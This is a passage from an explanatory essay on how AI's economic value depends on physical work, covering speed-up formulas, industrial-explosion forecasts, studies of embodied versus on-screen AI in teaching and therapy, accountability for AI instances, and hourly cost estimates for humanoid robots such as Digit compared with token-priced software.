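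Together, these studies suggest that between a third and somewhat under half of US work could be done through a computer, and that the rest requires someone or something to be physically present. This estimate is rough, because Epoch AI's author checked a small sample of the model's labels by hand and because an AI can't always do a task that a person could do remotely. We also can't tell from the share of jobs how much output would remain without the other jobs, since an architect's drawings, for example, are worth little if nobody can build the house. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warn that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't probably depend on each other.

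### How cheap thinking raises the value of physical action

A simple formula shows the effect of this dependence on a project that needs both kinds of work:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/s + p/b)

Here p is the share of the project's time that physical steps take before any speedup, s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and b is how many times faster the physical steps become. Computer engineers know a version of this formula as Amdahl's law.

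Suppose a company takes ten days to develop a pump part, with eight days of design and analysis and two days of machining and testing, so that p is 0.2. If software makes the design and analysis 100 times faster, those eight days shrink to about two hours, but the machining and testing still take two days. The project now takes 2.08 days, a speed-up of about 4.8. Even if the design and analysis took no time, the speed-up would be only 5. But if better machines also make the physical steps three times faster (b = 3), the project takes about three-quarters of a day, and the speed-up is about 13.

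The example also shows why faster thinking can make physical action more valuable. Before the software arrived, the faster machines would have let the company develop about 42 parts a year instead of 36 or 37, a gain of about six. With the software, the same machines raise the number from about 175 to almost 490, a gain of about 300. The larger gain is worth a lot of money only if somebody wants that many parts.

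The formula assumes that the steps stay in fixed proportion, so that every part needs the same two days of machining and testing however good the design is. In practice a company with cheap thinking would probably run more calculations and build fewer prototypes. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derived a more general formula that allows for this. For physical steps that don't get any faster, it can be written as:

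overall speed-up = ((1 − p)/sᵏ + p)^(−1/k)

In this version, p is the physical share of spending, not of time, and k is 1 minus the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch from one input to another when their relative prices change. With no switching, k is 1 and this reduces to the simple formula. With an elasticity of one half, the pump company's speed-up rises from 4.8 to about 13, and the upper limit with infinitely fast thinking rises from 5 to 25. The limit disappears only when the elasticity is 1 or more, because then enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of physical work.

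Jones concludes that AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but may do much less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up a large share of the work.

Forecasts for the whole economy depend largely on the elasticity. Epoch AI calculated that if AI increased the supply of remote workers by a factor of 100 to 1,000, US output would roughly double with an elasticity of 0.5 and grow more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. Even the doubling relies on physical work, because Epoch AI assumes that half of the people who lose remote jobs move to in-person jobs. Without that move, its formula gives an increase of only about 50 percent.

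Epoch AI considers the high elasticity more likely, mainly because US output fell by only about 9 percent in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers began working from home. This is weak evidence, since farm workers, drivers and nurses kept going to work that spring and the economy never had to replace what they did. Epoch AI acknowledges that many office tasks may have been suitable for remote work all along. It also cites estimates of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones, but some highly skilled work, such as surgery, is physical.

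Kording and Marinescu assume an elasticity below 1. They take the figure from studies of how easily machines and workers replace each other in manufacturing, which is also only a stand-in for the number they need. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, likewise treat tasks as weak links, so the scarcest task limits total output. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This preliminary estimate comes from a model that assumes a low elasticity, so it cannot confirm that the elasticity is low. Still, a low figure seems right for most individual products, since a house needs bricks however well it is planned. The figure may be somewhat higher for the whole economy, because people can also shift their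 spending from furniture to games.

Physical work can become more valuable without raising the hourly price of a robot's time. According to Kording and Marinescu, the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while robots get cheaper much more slowly. Software therefore takes over desk work first, and people move into physical jobs. Cheaper AI makes each of these workers more productive, which raises wages, but more of them share the same tools and buildings, which lowers wages. In their main simulation, wages first rise and then fall. Robots would then compete with many former desk workers willing to do physical work for less.

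### Robots that build robots

All of this treats physical capacity as scarce. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought argued that it might not stay scarce, because robots can build factories that make more robots. It calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion. In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill divide this explosion into three phases. First, AI systems direct human workers, then automated factories reproduce themselves without people, and eventually machines build things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for a physical economy that doubles every week. They also think the argument for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

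Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast such growth could be with existing production methods. He starts from US government tables that record the buildings and equipment each of 402 industries held in 2017 and what each bought from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining used in aluminium smelting. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, assumes all output goes into expanding the economy, and uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the highest growth rate the tables allow. In this calculation, output doubles about once a year. It doubles in well under two years after allowing for construction time, and every 20 months if people consume half of the output.

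Growth is this fast mainly because the economy can manufacture its own workers. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since there would be nobody to staff many more factories. The result hardly depends on robot prices, because robots and chips make up a small share of total output. Starting from today's economy, though, Binder expects the first doubling to take several years. Electricity generation, which needs a lot of equipment, would take about four.

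The calculation shows what would follow if robots could do all the work in these industries, but not whether they could keep up with people, because the tables describe factories that people ran. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and that people have worked through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. This is plausible, but language models became good at office work well before robots could handle objects reliably, so skill at office work is not a dependable sign of skill at handling objects. A weekly doubling would be about 50 times faster than Binder's yearly one and would need production methods that nobody has yet.

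Binder answers most of the practical objections that critics have raised. He points out that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth. But a small share can become a large one when everything else gets cheaper, just as two days of machining came to dominate the pump project. Binder also says his growth rate leaves out the rising cost of extracting materials as the best deposits run out.

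In the near term, robot makers are more likely to run short of parts than of ore. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Each needs dozens of reducers, which are precision gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world now makes enough reducers for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of them went to humanoids. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and usually two years or more in the West. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, so their estimate covers only the beginning of an industrial explosion.

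Energy limits would slow the process but probably not stop it. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

Binder argues that banning robot factories in one place would move them to another, and that the profits would always tempt some government to allow them. He offers no data for this political claim. A robot industry also needs land, power lines, ore and many suppliers, and a country willing to host it may not have them all.

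Binder argues that there would be demand for so much output, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. But a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings, which would take less than four years at Binder's full speed. After that, growth would have to come from things people don't yet buy, such as custom-built mansions, or from states and companies competing to own the most machines.

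Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one instead. The simple formula gives the same limit when p is 0.05. Production could reach that limit only if the freed workers could learn the remaining task and lived where it needs doing.

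Jones and Tonetti expect much slower growth. In their model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Most of the difference arises because Binder begins with AI that can do all the work, while Jones and Tonetti model how long it takes AI to reach that point.

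### The physical upkeep of AI

AI systems depend on physical work even when they do none of it. People make their chips in factories, build, cool and repair their data centres, and supply fuel, spare parts and maintenance to the power plants that run them. An AI without a body can detect that a cooling pump is failing, order a new one and book a technician, but someone else has to fit it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported that the AI boom had doubled the share of US output that goes to computing infrastructure.

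The AI industry as a whole depends on physical work in an ordinary economic way, as a bank depends on roofers. The people who build power plants are paid to do so and don't need to know or care what the electricity is for. This dependence doesn't give any particular AI instance a reason to have a body, because the instance's operator can buy maintenance along with the computing time.

Robots could gradually take over this work, but they would need a lot of human labour first. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 car factories of the largest kind, with some 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. To end their dependence on people, robots would have to be able to make a pump as well as replace one, and also make its steel and the machines that shape the steel. If each task can hold up the rest, a few that only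 people can do would keep the whole chain dependent on human labour. Binder assumes a fully automated economy, in which this dependence has already ended.

### Value to the economy and value to the mind

Suppose a robot repairs a bridge. Drivers save time, the city avoids the cost of a new bridge, and the robot's owner gets paid. None of this shows that the mind controlling the robot has gained anything.

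Hanson told io9 that once companies can make computers for brain emulations (ems) quickly, wages for each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs: the hardware that runs the em, the training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. This sum does not include the value of the bridge. If an em asked for a large share of that value, the city could hire a copy of another trained em for little more than the cost of running the copy. An em in a robot would therefore earn about as much as an equally trained em at a virtual desk, or somewhat more if ems found the body unpleasant and somewhat less if they enjoyed being outdoors.

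While robots are scarce, their owners can charge well above what it costs to make and run them. An em that owned its robot would also receive this money, but as an owner rather than as a worker. Hanson points out that prices depend on supply and demand, not on who owns what.

Today's trained models earn no wages, and the companies that run them collect the payment. A body might still help a model complete a task it has been given. If robots did multiply as fast as Binder calculates, competition would eventually push the price of their work down towards its cost, and most of the gain would go to the people who use the bridge.

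## How people respond to an AI with a body

Teaching, counselling and selling seldom involve moving objects, but people mostly do them face to face. An AI can already do much of the talking in this work through a screen or speaker. If people learn more from it, trust it more or tell it more when it is physically in the room, a body helps it do the work even if it never handles an object.

### Presence and shape

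Comparing a robot with an ordinary chatbot reveals little about bodies, because the robot usually also has a face and a voice. Researchers therefore show people the same agent in three forms: a robot in the room, the same robot on video, and an animated character on a screen. The agent speaks the same lines each time and, as far as possible, makes the same gestures. If people respond differently to the robot in the room than to the robot on video, the cause is its presence, since its shape hasn't changed. Presence can't explain a difference between responses to the robot on video and the animated character, because both are on a screen.

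In an early experiment, reported in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge and colleagues had participants move books with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on live video. Participants readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request when it was physically present.

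*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments comparing robots in the room with robots or virtual agents on a screen. People found robots more persuasive, judged them more favourably and performed better themselves when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. When a physical robot and a virtual agent both appeared on a screen, people responded to them in much the same way. Li concluded that the benefit comes from a robot's presence in the room rather than from its having a physical body. If so, an animated character would work about as well as a robot on a video call.

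A robot's physical presence could plausibly affect how people respond to it. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), a review that favours physical robots, gives distance, gaze and gesture as reasons. A robot can turn its head towards a particular cup on the table, whereas it is hard to tell what a face on a flat screen is looking at. Size and distance may not fully explain the effect. A pilot study, *Are robots social beings?*, matched a physical and a virtual robot for size, distance and way of responding, and people still reported more social presence, the feeling of being with someone, with the physical one.

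Li's survey recorded which version did better in each experiment but did not average the sizes of the advantages, so a trivial advantage counted as much as a large one.

### What the averages show

Later reviews that calculated averages found much smaller differences. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined 34 studies that compared robots in the room with similar robots shown on screens or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how human the robots seemed, how socially present they felt or how engaged people were.

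They concluded that virtual versions are viable substitutes, but their data don't quite establish this. Each average came from only 9 to 11 studies, typically with a few dozen participants each. For engagement, the average difference was a correlation of 0.19, apparently in favour of the robot in the room. The margin of error ran from almost no difference to about 0.41, which would be substantial. The results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so physical presence may help in some situations and not in others.

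*Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a larger analysis, pooled 30 studies with 1,944 participants on whether people accept a robot, including whether they trust it, enjoy it and intend to use it. The average effect was 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.16, which makes a big effect less likely. The analysis used the same statistical approach as Esterwood and colleagues and probably shares some of their studies, so it is not fully independent support.

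People's behaviour may differ from what they report on a questionnaire. Esterwood and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues in which physical robots did better on objective measures, such as observed behaviour, but not on people's own ratings. Esterwood and colleagues did not find this pattern for engagement in their own analysis.

Teaching is a more practical test because researchers can measure what pupils know afterwards. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, collected 78 studies with control groups, covering 4,819 people. Pupils taught by robots outscored those who had no teaching by 0.75 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, but outscored those taught by tablets, laptops or virtual robots by only 0.20. With a 0.20 advantage, the average pupil taught by a robot would score higher than about 58 percent of pupils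 taught on a screen.

Even this small advantage may not come from the body. In three of the four studies where robots outperformed screens by the most, the robot also offered more interactive features, such as a question-and-answer module or extra apps, which a tablet could have run too.

Robots that replaced the teacher did about as well as human teachers (−0.06), while robots that assisted a teacher raised scores by 0.88 compared with a teacher alone. A teacher with a good tablet program might do just as well as one with a robot.

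Children's social and emotional skills also improved slightly more with physical robots than with virtual ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development*, combined 66 studies with 3,468 participants. The average benefit was 0.33 standard deviations for physical robots and 0.23 for virtual ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 8 of the 166 results concerned virtual robots, so the study provides little evidence about whether the body helped.

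### Robots that use language models

Most of the robots in these reviews followed scripts or had a hidden person controlling them. Researchers can now use language models to give a robot and a chatbot the same conversational ability and vary the body.

In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared a robot with a chatbot in an experiment with 60 people. Each participant read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money troubles, then discussed her with either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or a chatbot on a laptop. Both spoke aloud, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked the participant to help with a fundraiser by stuffing envelopes. People offered an average of 3.7 hours after talking to the robot and 3.8 after talking to the chatbot. Their ratings of trust, liking and social presence did not differ significantly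 either. With 15 people in each of four groups, the experiment could only have detected a large effect. The reported test statistics also fit a sample of 30 rather than 60, which makes the result even less reliable.

A longer experiment at the University of Southern California initially seemed more encouraging for robots. Students did daily exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to recognise and change unhelpful thoughts. Fourteen of them had Blossom, a small crocheted robot, on their desks at home. It read out replies from the language model GPT-3.5, tilted its head and moved as if breathing. Another 12 used a text chatbot with the same model. Both groups typed their answers.

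In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) analysed what the students wrote. Between the first day and the last, the share of answers that revealed personal opinions, judgements or emotions rose from 27 to 42 percent with the robot and fell from 20 to 12 percent with the chatbot. This is the best evidence here that a body can change a relationship over time. It is also evidence against the suspicion that people like robots only while they are new.

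But the students did not clearly benefit more from the robot. *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reported health results from what appears to be the same experiment, with a third group of 12 students who filled in worksheets. General distress fell significantly with the robot and the worksheets, but not with the chatbot, and it fell most with the worksheets. Anxiety dropped significantly after sessions on five of the eight compulsory days with the robot and on two with the chatbot, but the chatbot group had been much less anxious to begin with and so had less room to improve. When the researchers adjusted for starting anxiety, the robot and chatbot groups both ended their sessions between 6 and 7 points lower than the worksheet group, with almost no difference between them.

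In the second week, when the exercises were optional, students used the chatbot on an average of 3.7 days and the robot on 2.1. The difference was not significant, but it does not suggest that the robot encouraged more use. Only the robot spoke, so students may have been more open with it because they heard its replies. A third group using a speaking chatbot would have helped to test this.

*Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* found that people kept to an online therapy programme better and were more satisfied when a robot guided them, but their mood and loneliness did not improve significantly. The programme lasted only three sessions, and most participants were fairly healthy at the start.

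Showing a face on a screen doesn't seem to give an AI the benefits of physical presence. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants gave an on-screen virtual human 7.05 out of 10 for trust and a voice alone 7.5. They also rated the voice more effective. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants, but they fit Li's view that shape adds little without physical presence.

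Physical robots can also be irritating. Participants in *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) thought the robot's voice and gestures had an impact, but some found it exhausting because they couldn't interrupt it and had to wait a long time for answers. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, one older person in the Netherlands said Misty, a physical robot, felt "more like a human being in the house" than Lizz, a character on a tablet. Other participants disliked Misty's noise and size, and a caregiver saw no real difference between the two except in looks.

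### Novelty, bias and ordinary use

Meeting a robot is still unusual, and most experiments are short. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, about a quarter of the results with a known duration came from sessions of 13 minutes or less. De Winter and colleagues note that the extra motivation from a robot's novelty typically fades quickly. The students in Kian's study became more open over two weeks, but that is a short time to have a companion or a teacher.

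Researchers who like robots may also report them too favourably. De Winter and colleagues asked Google's Gemini model to rate how positively each paper described its robot, and more positive papers tended to report larger effects. This is weak evidence of bias, since good results may themselves make researchers more positive. The difference between regions is stronger evidence. The average advantage over control groups was 0.17 in European studies and 0.53 elsewhere, and the choice of control group did not explain the difference. Statistical checks by Esterwood's and Zhang's teams found no clear sign that journals had left out negative results, but such checks can easily miss a bias when there are few studies.

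More than a billion people use AI, nearly all of them through a phone or computer, and many ask chatbots for advice or company. People evidently don't need a machine to have a body before they will confide in it. Chatbots' popularity doesn't show that a body adds nothing, because they are also cheap and always available. Experiments remove much of that advantage by lending people a robot and setting it up for them, though someone who wants to talk on the bus will still use a phone.

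If a body makes an AI more persuasive, the benefit goes to whoever decides what it persuades people to do. *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking* describes a study by Correia and colleagues in which people judged a selfish agent more harshly when it had no body. People may therefore excuse behaviour from an AI with a body that they would object to from one on a screen. Trust also depends on what is at stake. In *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), people trusted an AI repair guide less when they had to connect real wires than when they dragged pictures of wires on a screen.

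### Identity and accountability

A body might also make it easier to keep track of an artificial mind. A robot is in one place at a time, and its hardware has one continuous history. A witness can describe it, an investigator can examine it, and a court can order its owner to lock it away. A software instance has no such fixed place, and its operator can copy or replace it between messages. If an online assistant misled a customer yesterday, the customer can't easily tell whether the same assistant is answering today.

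The weakness of this argument is that a body identifies a machine, but the mind inside can change. An owner can install a different model, or a remote operator can take over. Kian's robots stayed on the students' desks for two weeks, but the language model kept no memory of earlier sessions. Some students believed it did, because it occasionally talked as if it remembered them or had plans for next time. All 14 robots also used the same model. If a fault in the model had caused one robot to give dangerous advice, taking that robot away would have left the same fault in the other 13.

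In *Does a Mind Need a Body?*, a published debate between McKeown and Lawrence, McKeown argues that what people owe an artificial being depends partly on what its body allows it to do. But his main argument, that every mind needs a body, relies on the premise that everything that exists is physical, and he is willing to widen the meaning of "body" to fit new kinds of mind. A rack of computers might then qualify, so the argument is no reason to prefer a robot. Lawrence replies that people tend to use "body" as a familiar stand-in for whatever makes human thought possible. The same habit may make a robot seem easier to blame, since every mind people have held responsible so far has had a body.

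Operators can give software an identity by other means, such as assigning each instance an account with limited permissions and a secret cryptographic key. The instance signs its messages and orders with the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. A log can record which version of the model was running, what instructions it received and what it did. If the operator has also saved the instance's state, investigators can rerun it in the same situation and see how it responds, which they cannot do with a human suspect.

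These methods can fail too. A key is data, so someone who copies an instance may also copy its key. To prevent this, engineers can store the key in a chip designed never to release it, so only the computer with that chip can sign. This ties the identity to one physical place without a robot body, like the sealed "skulls" that Hanson suggested for uploads. A log is poor evidence if the operator can edit it, so somebody else should hold a copy. A valid signature shows which key approved a payment, but not who tricked the instance into making it.

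A visible body is most useful to bystanders. A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot can't access its log, but can see which way it went and read the number on its side. This helps with harm that robots do in public places, but not with harm done online, such as a fraudulent email.

Besides identifying the culprit, holding it to account requires someone to pay for the damage and prevent it from happening again. Companies have no bodies, but courts can hold them to account through their registered names, accounts and assets. Today's AI models own nothing, so the people and companies that make, own or run them have to pay. Confiscating a robot would punish its owner. Confiscation might deter an em that had only one body and no copies, but an em with a recent archive elsewhere would have much less to lose.

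## What an hour of a robot costs, next to an hour of software

Whether a body's benefits give an economic advantage depends on what the robot costs. Published estimates range from $2 an hour to more than $35, mostly because they assume different prices, working hours and output per hour.

### The price of a Digit

A robot's cost for the work that a person does in one hour is:

cost per hour of human work = (P + D + M) / (H × T)

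P is the yearly cost of buying or leasing the robot, D is the cost of deploying it divided by the number of years it lasts, and M is the yearly cost of maintenance and software. H is the number of hours it works in a year. T is its throughput, the amount of work it does in an hour compared with a person. A robot with a throughput of 0.5 takes two hours to do what a person does in one, so an hour's worth of human work costs twice as much as running the robot for an hour.

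The most detailed public figures come from Agility Robotics, an American company whose walking robot, Digit, moves plastic boxes called totes in warehouses and factories. Agility disclosed its prices in a securities filing in September 2026. Customers can lease the newest Digit for $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus a single deployment fee of $25,000 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility expects each robot to last five years, so the lease and deployment fee together average $107,000 a year. Customers can also buy a Digit for about $200,000, pay $20,000 for deployment, and then pay $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over five years, that averages about $80,000 a year.

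The table shows the resulting cost per hour, if Digit works as fast as a person. The last two columns show how many hours a week the robot must work to cost the same per hour as a worker at $30.50 an hour, the wage with benefits that Agility uses for comparison.

| | 40 hours a week | 80 hours a week | 120 hours a week | Break-even, equal throughput | Break-even, half throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
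| Lease | $51 | $26 | $17 | 67 hours | 135 hours |
| Purchase | $38 | $19 | $13 | 50 hours | 101 hours |

A robot that works 40 of the 168 hours in a week is in use 24 percent of the time, and one that works 120 hours is in use 71 percent of the time. Agility assumes 120 hours in its financial model. A leased Digit that worked half as fast as a person would have to run for more than 19 hours every day to break even, which would leave little time for charging and repairs.

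The break-even point also depends on the wage. Agility assumes that wages rise by 5 percent a year. If the lease price stayed the same, this would lower the average break-even over five years from 67 to about 61 hours a week. But Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, an analysis for a venture capital firm, puts the cost of American warehouse labour at only $24 to $28 an hour, including benefits or an agency's fee. At those wages, a leased Digit has to work 73 to 86 hours a week to break even. Many warehouses don't have that much work for it. Sankar points out that some sites run a single shift in quiet months, and that the customer still pays the full $8,500.

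Agility says a customer who buys a Digit recovers the initial investment in about 1.1 years. Huxiu's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), an article on how long humanoid robots take to pay for themselves, explains the calculation. A Digit working 120 hours a week would replace about $190,000 of wages in its first year, and Agility compares this with the machine's $200,000 price. The comparison leaves out deployment, software and maintenance, which would raise the payback time to about 1.4 years. A Digit working 40 hours a week would not pay for itself within its five-year life, even with rising wages.

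Leasing costs $135,000 more than buying over five years, but it protects the customer if the robot wears out or becomes obsolete early. If a Digit lasted only three years, owning it would cost about $109,000 a year, almost exactly as much as leasing. Sankar suspects that older robots have been retired before the end of their planned lives, because in 2025 Agility reduced the book value of its equipment, most of which is robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million. Agility gave no reason for the reduction.

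Few customers have paid these prices. Agility had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. About $213,000 of those sales came from the category that includes lease payments, enough to lease one robot for 25 months at $8,500 a month. Its largest order is for 1,000 robots over three years, at about $100,000 per robot per year, but depends on Agility meeting milestones. The buyer also receives rights to Agility shares as the robots go into service, which lowers the real price. All Digits together have worked a little over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about two robots' working lifetimes under the assumptions in Agility's model.

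### Why estimates run from $2 to more than $35

The $2 estimate comes from *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), a forecast by the consulting firm Roland Berger. It applies to advanced robots that cost $20,000 to $30,000, a price the firm expects in 2035. The study doesn't break the $2 down, but the firm's press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), describes it as running costs that robots could reach in the future. According to Minevich's opinion piece *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (2026), the $2 covers energy, software, network connections and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself.

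The $2 figure leaves out the price of the robot, but a $25,000 machine used 120 hours a week for five years adds only 80 cents an hour, or $2.40 at 40 hours a week. The low running costs are a more doubtful assumption. Agility charges $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which is almost $6 an hour even at 120 hours a week. Sankar reports that servicing a robot costs Agility about $15,000 a year, or $2.40 an hour on the same schedule. To reach $2, a robot maker would have to service its machines for less than Agility expects to spend. It would also need more durable parts, since Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use.

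Minevich cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan of $10 to $12 an hour, but doesn't say what it includes. In his own example, a $90,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $9 an hour, or perhaps $12 with maintenance and other expenses. JPMorgan also estimates that it currently takes about two humanoid robots to match one worker. If its hourly figure is for a single robot, it would cost $20 to $24 for robots to do an hour of human work.

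Morgan Stanley makes the opposite assumption about throughput. *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans* (2025) reports that the bank's analysts expected one robot at $5 an hour to replace two people who each earn $25 an hour. An hour of one person's work would then cost $2.50. The two banks' assumptions about throughput differ by a factor of four, which is more than their hourly prices differ. Morgan Stanley's analysts were describing what robots could become, while JPMorgan's estimate is about robots now, and the evidence from real workplaces is much closer to JPMorgan's.

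Estimates above $35 an hour come from reports on early industrial use. Minevich explains that they can be this high because the robots stand idle for much of the day and need a lot of human supervision. These estimates are close to the $38 an hour that a purchased Digit costs on a single shift.

Most other forecasts lie between these extremes and depend on robots becoming cheaper. The research firm IDTechEx expects the average price of a humanoid robot to fall from about $114,700 in 2024 to around $37,000 in 2030. According to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*, robots that work long hours in industry could then cost less than $5 an hour. The investment bank William Blair, in *The sub 10 dollar hourly wage*, more cautiously expects a cost of less than $10 an hour by the early 2030s.

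Agility's targets offer a check on these forecasts. Sankar reports that the parts for a Digit cost about $150,000, and that Agility hopes to reduce this to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 when it builds 10,000. Delivery and installation cost another $15,000, and servicing costs $75,000 over five years. At today's parts cost, Agility spends $240,000 on each robot over those five years, or $7.70 an hour if the robot works 120 hours a week. At the lowest target it would spend $120,000, or $3.85 an hour. A price under $5 is therefore possible on Agility's figures, but only if the robot works 120 hours a week and Agility adds almost nothing for research, overheads and profit. On a 40-hour week the same robot would cost $11.50 an hour before any profit.

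At that stage, servicing would make up more than 60 percent of the total, so cheaper parts would save little. Further savings would have to come from robots that break down less often.

### What robots get done in an hour

Throughput is the least certain number in the formula. According to Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), Digits have moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse near Atlanta with about 98 percent accuracy, so somebody may have to correct around one tote in 50. Rojas (2026) points out in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* that Agility has not published how many totes a Digit moves in an hour. Without that figure, nobody outside the company and its customers can compare a Digit's speed with a person's.

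Huxiu describes a project at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where robots from Figure, another American company, loaded sheet-metal parts for ten hours a day, five days a week. They ran for more than 1,250 hours and moved more than 90,000 parts, an average of about 72 an hour. Figure's targets were an 84-second work cycle, correct placement of more than 99 percent of parts, and no shifts in which a person had to pause or reset the robot. Neither company has published how often people stepped in, what the robots cost or how much BMW saved. A 50-hour week would be just long enough for a purchased Digit to break even at equal throughput, but too short for a leased one.

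The clearest record of throughput comes from a postal sorting centre in Shenzhen, where robots from the Chinese company Robotera pick parcels out of a pile and place them on a conveyor belt. Huxiu reports that they handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests, but only about 100 when they started at the centre. The lighting was poor, many parcels were soft or oddly shaped, and the robots sometimes lost their connection or stopped. Engineers arrived in November 2025 and spent months retraining the models by day and watching the robots at night. By March 2026 the robots handled about 900 parcels an hour, and by the end of May about 1,200, as fast as the centre's most skilled workers.

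This is a large improvement for half a year, and it shows how misleading an hourly price can be. If a robot costs $17 an hour to run and works at a tenth of human speed, the work a person does in an hour costs $170. After a twelvefold improvement, the same work costs about $14. This leaves out the cost of the engineers during those months, which Robotera has not published. Its robots also have an easier task than most, since they move every parcel from a pile to a belt.

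Human supervision adds an hourly cost that running a robot for longer doesn't reduce. If one worker at $30.50 an hour looks after four robots, each robot costs an extra $7.60 for every hour it runs, and a leased Digit on a 120-hour week costs $25 an hour instead of $17. A robot that needs help also stops working until help arrives, so it gets less done. Huxiu found no project whose owner had published the price, working hours, interventions and savings together, so claims that humanoid robots are cheaper than people still rest partly on assumptions.

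### Cheap robots

Some Chinese robots cost far less than a Digit. Modern Robotics lists Unitree's R1 Air at $4,900, its G1 at $13,500 and its H2 at $29,900, before tax and shipping. AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, sells two of its models for $25,600 and $44,560. The H2 already costs no more than Roland Berger expects an advanced robot to cost in 2035, so the price of the machine can't be the main obstacle.

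These buyers are paying mostly for hardware. A G1 that lasted five years would cost $1.30 an hour on a 40-hour week. If it also needed the deployment, software and maintenance that Agility charges for, the total would be about $20 an hour, and the robot itself would be only 6 percent of that. A cheap robot may also be smaller and weaker, and do less work in an hour. Roland Berger describes entry-level models as compact machines with a limited range of tasks, and concedes in *Humanoid robots why the convergence moment is now* that there are "only very few productive use cases of humanoid robots" today.

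Cheap robots could still change the calculation. A company that loses little when a $13,500 robot stands idle can afford to use it for only a few hours a week, if it can also buy support by the hour. American companies may face another difficulty, because the US Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its list of banned imports, according to *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026).

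### An hour of software

Companies that run AI models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. In late 2025, for example, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. It charged a tenth of the normal reading price for text the model had processed shortly before, because it could reuse some of the earlier calculations. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the two examples below only illustrate the calculation.

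A light agent, such as one that answers customers' emails, might read 200,000 tokens of messages, account records and instructions in an hour and write 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words. The reading costs $1 and the writing 50 cents, for a total of $1.50 an hour.

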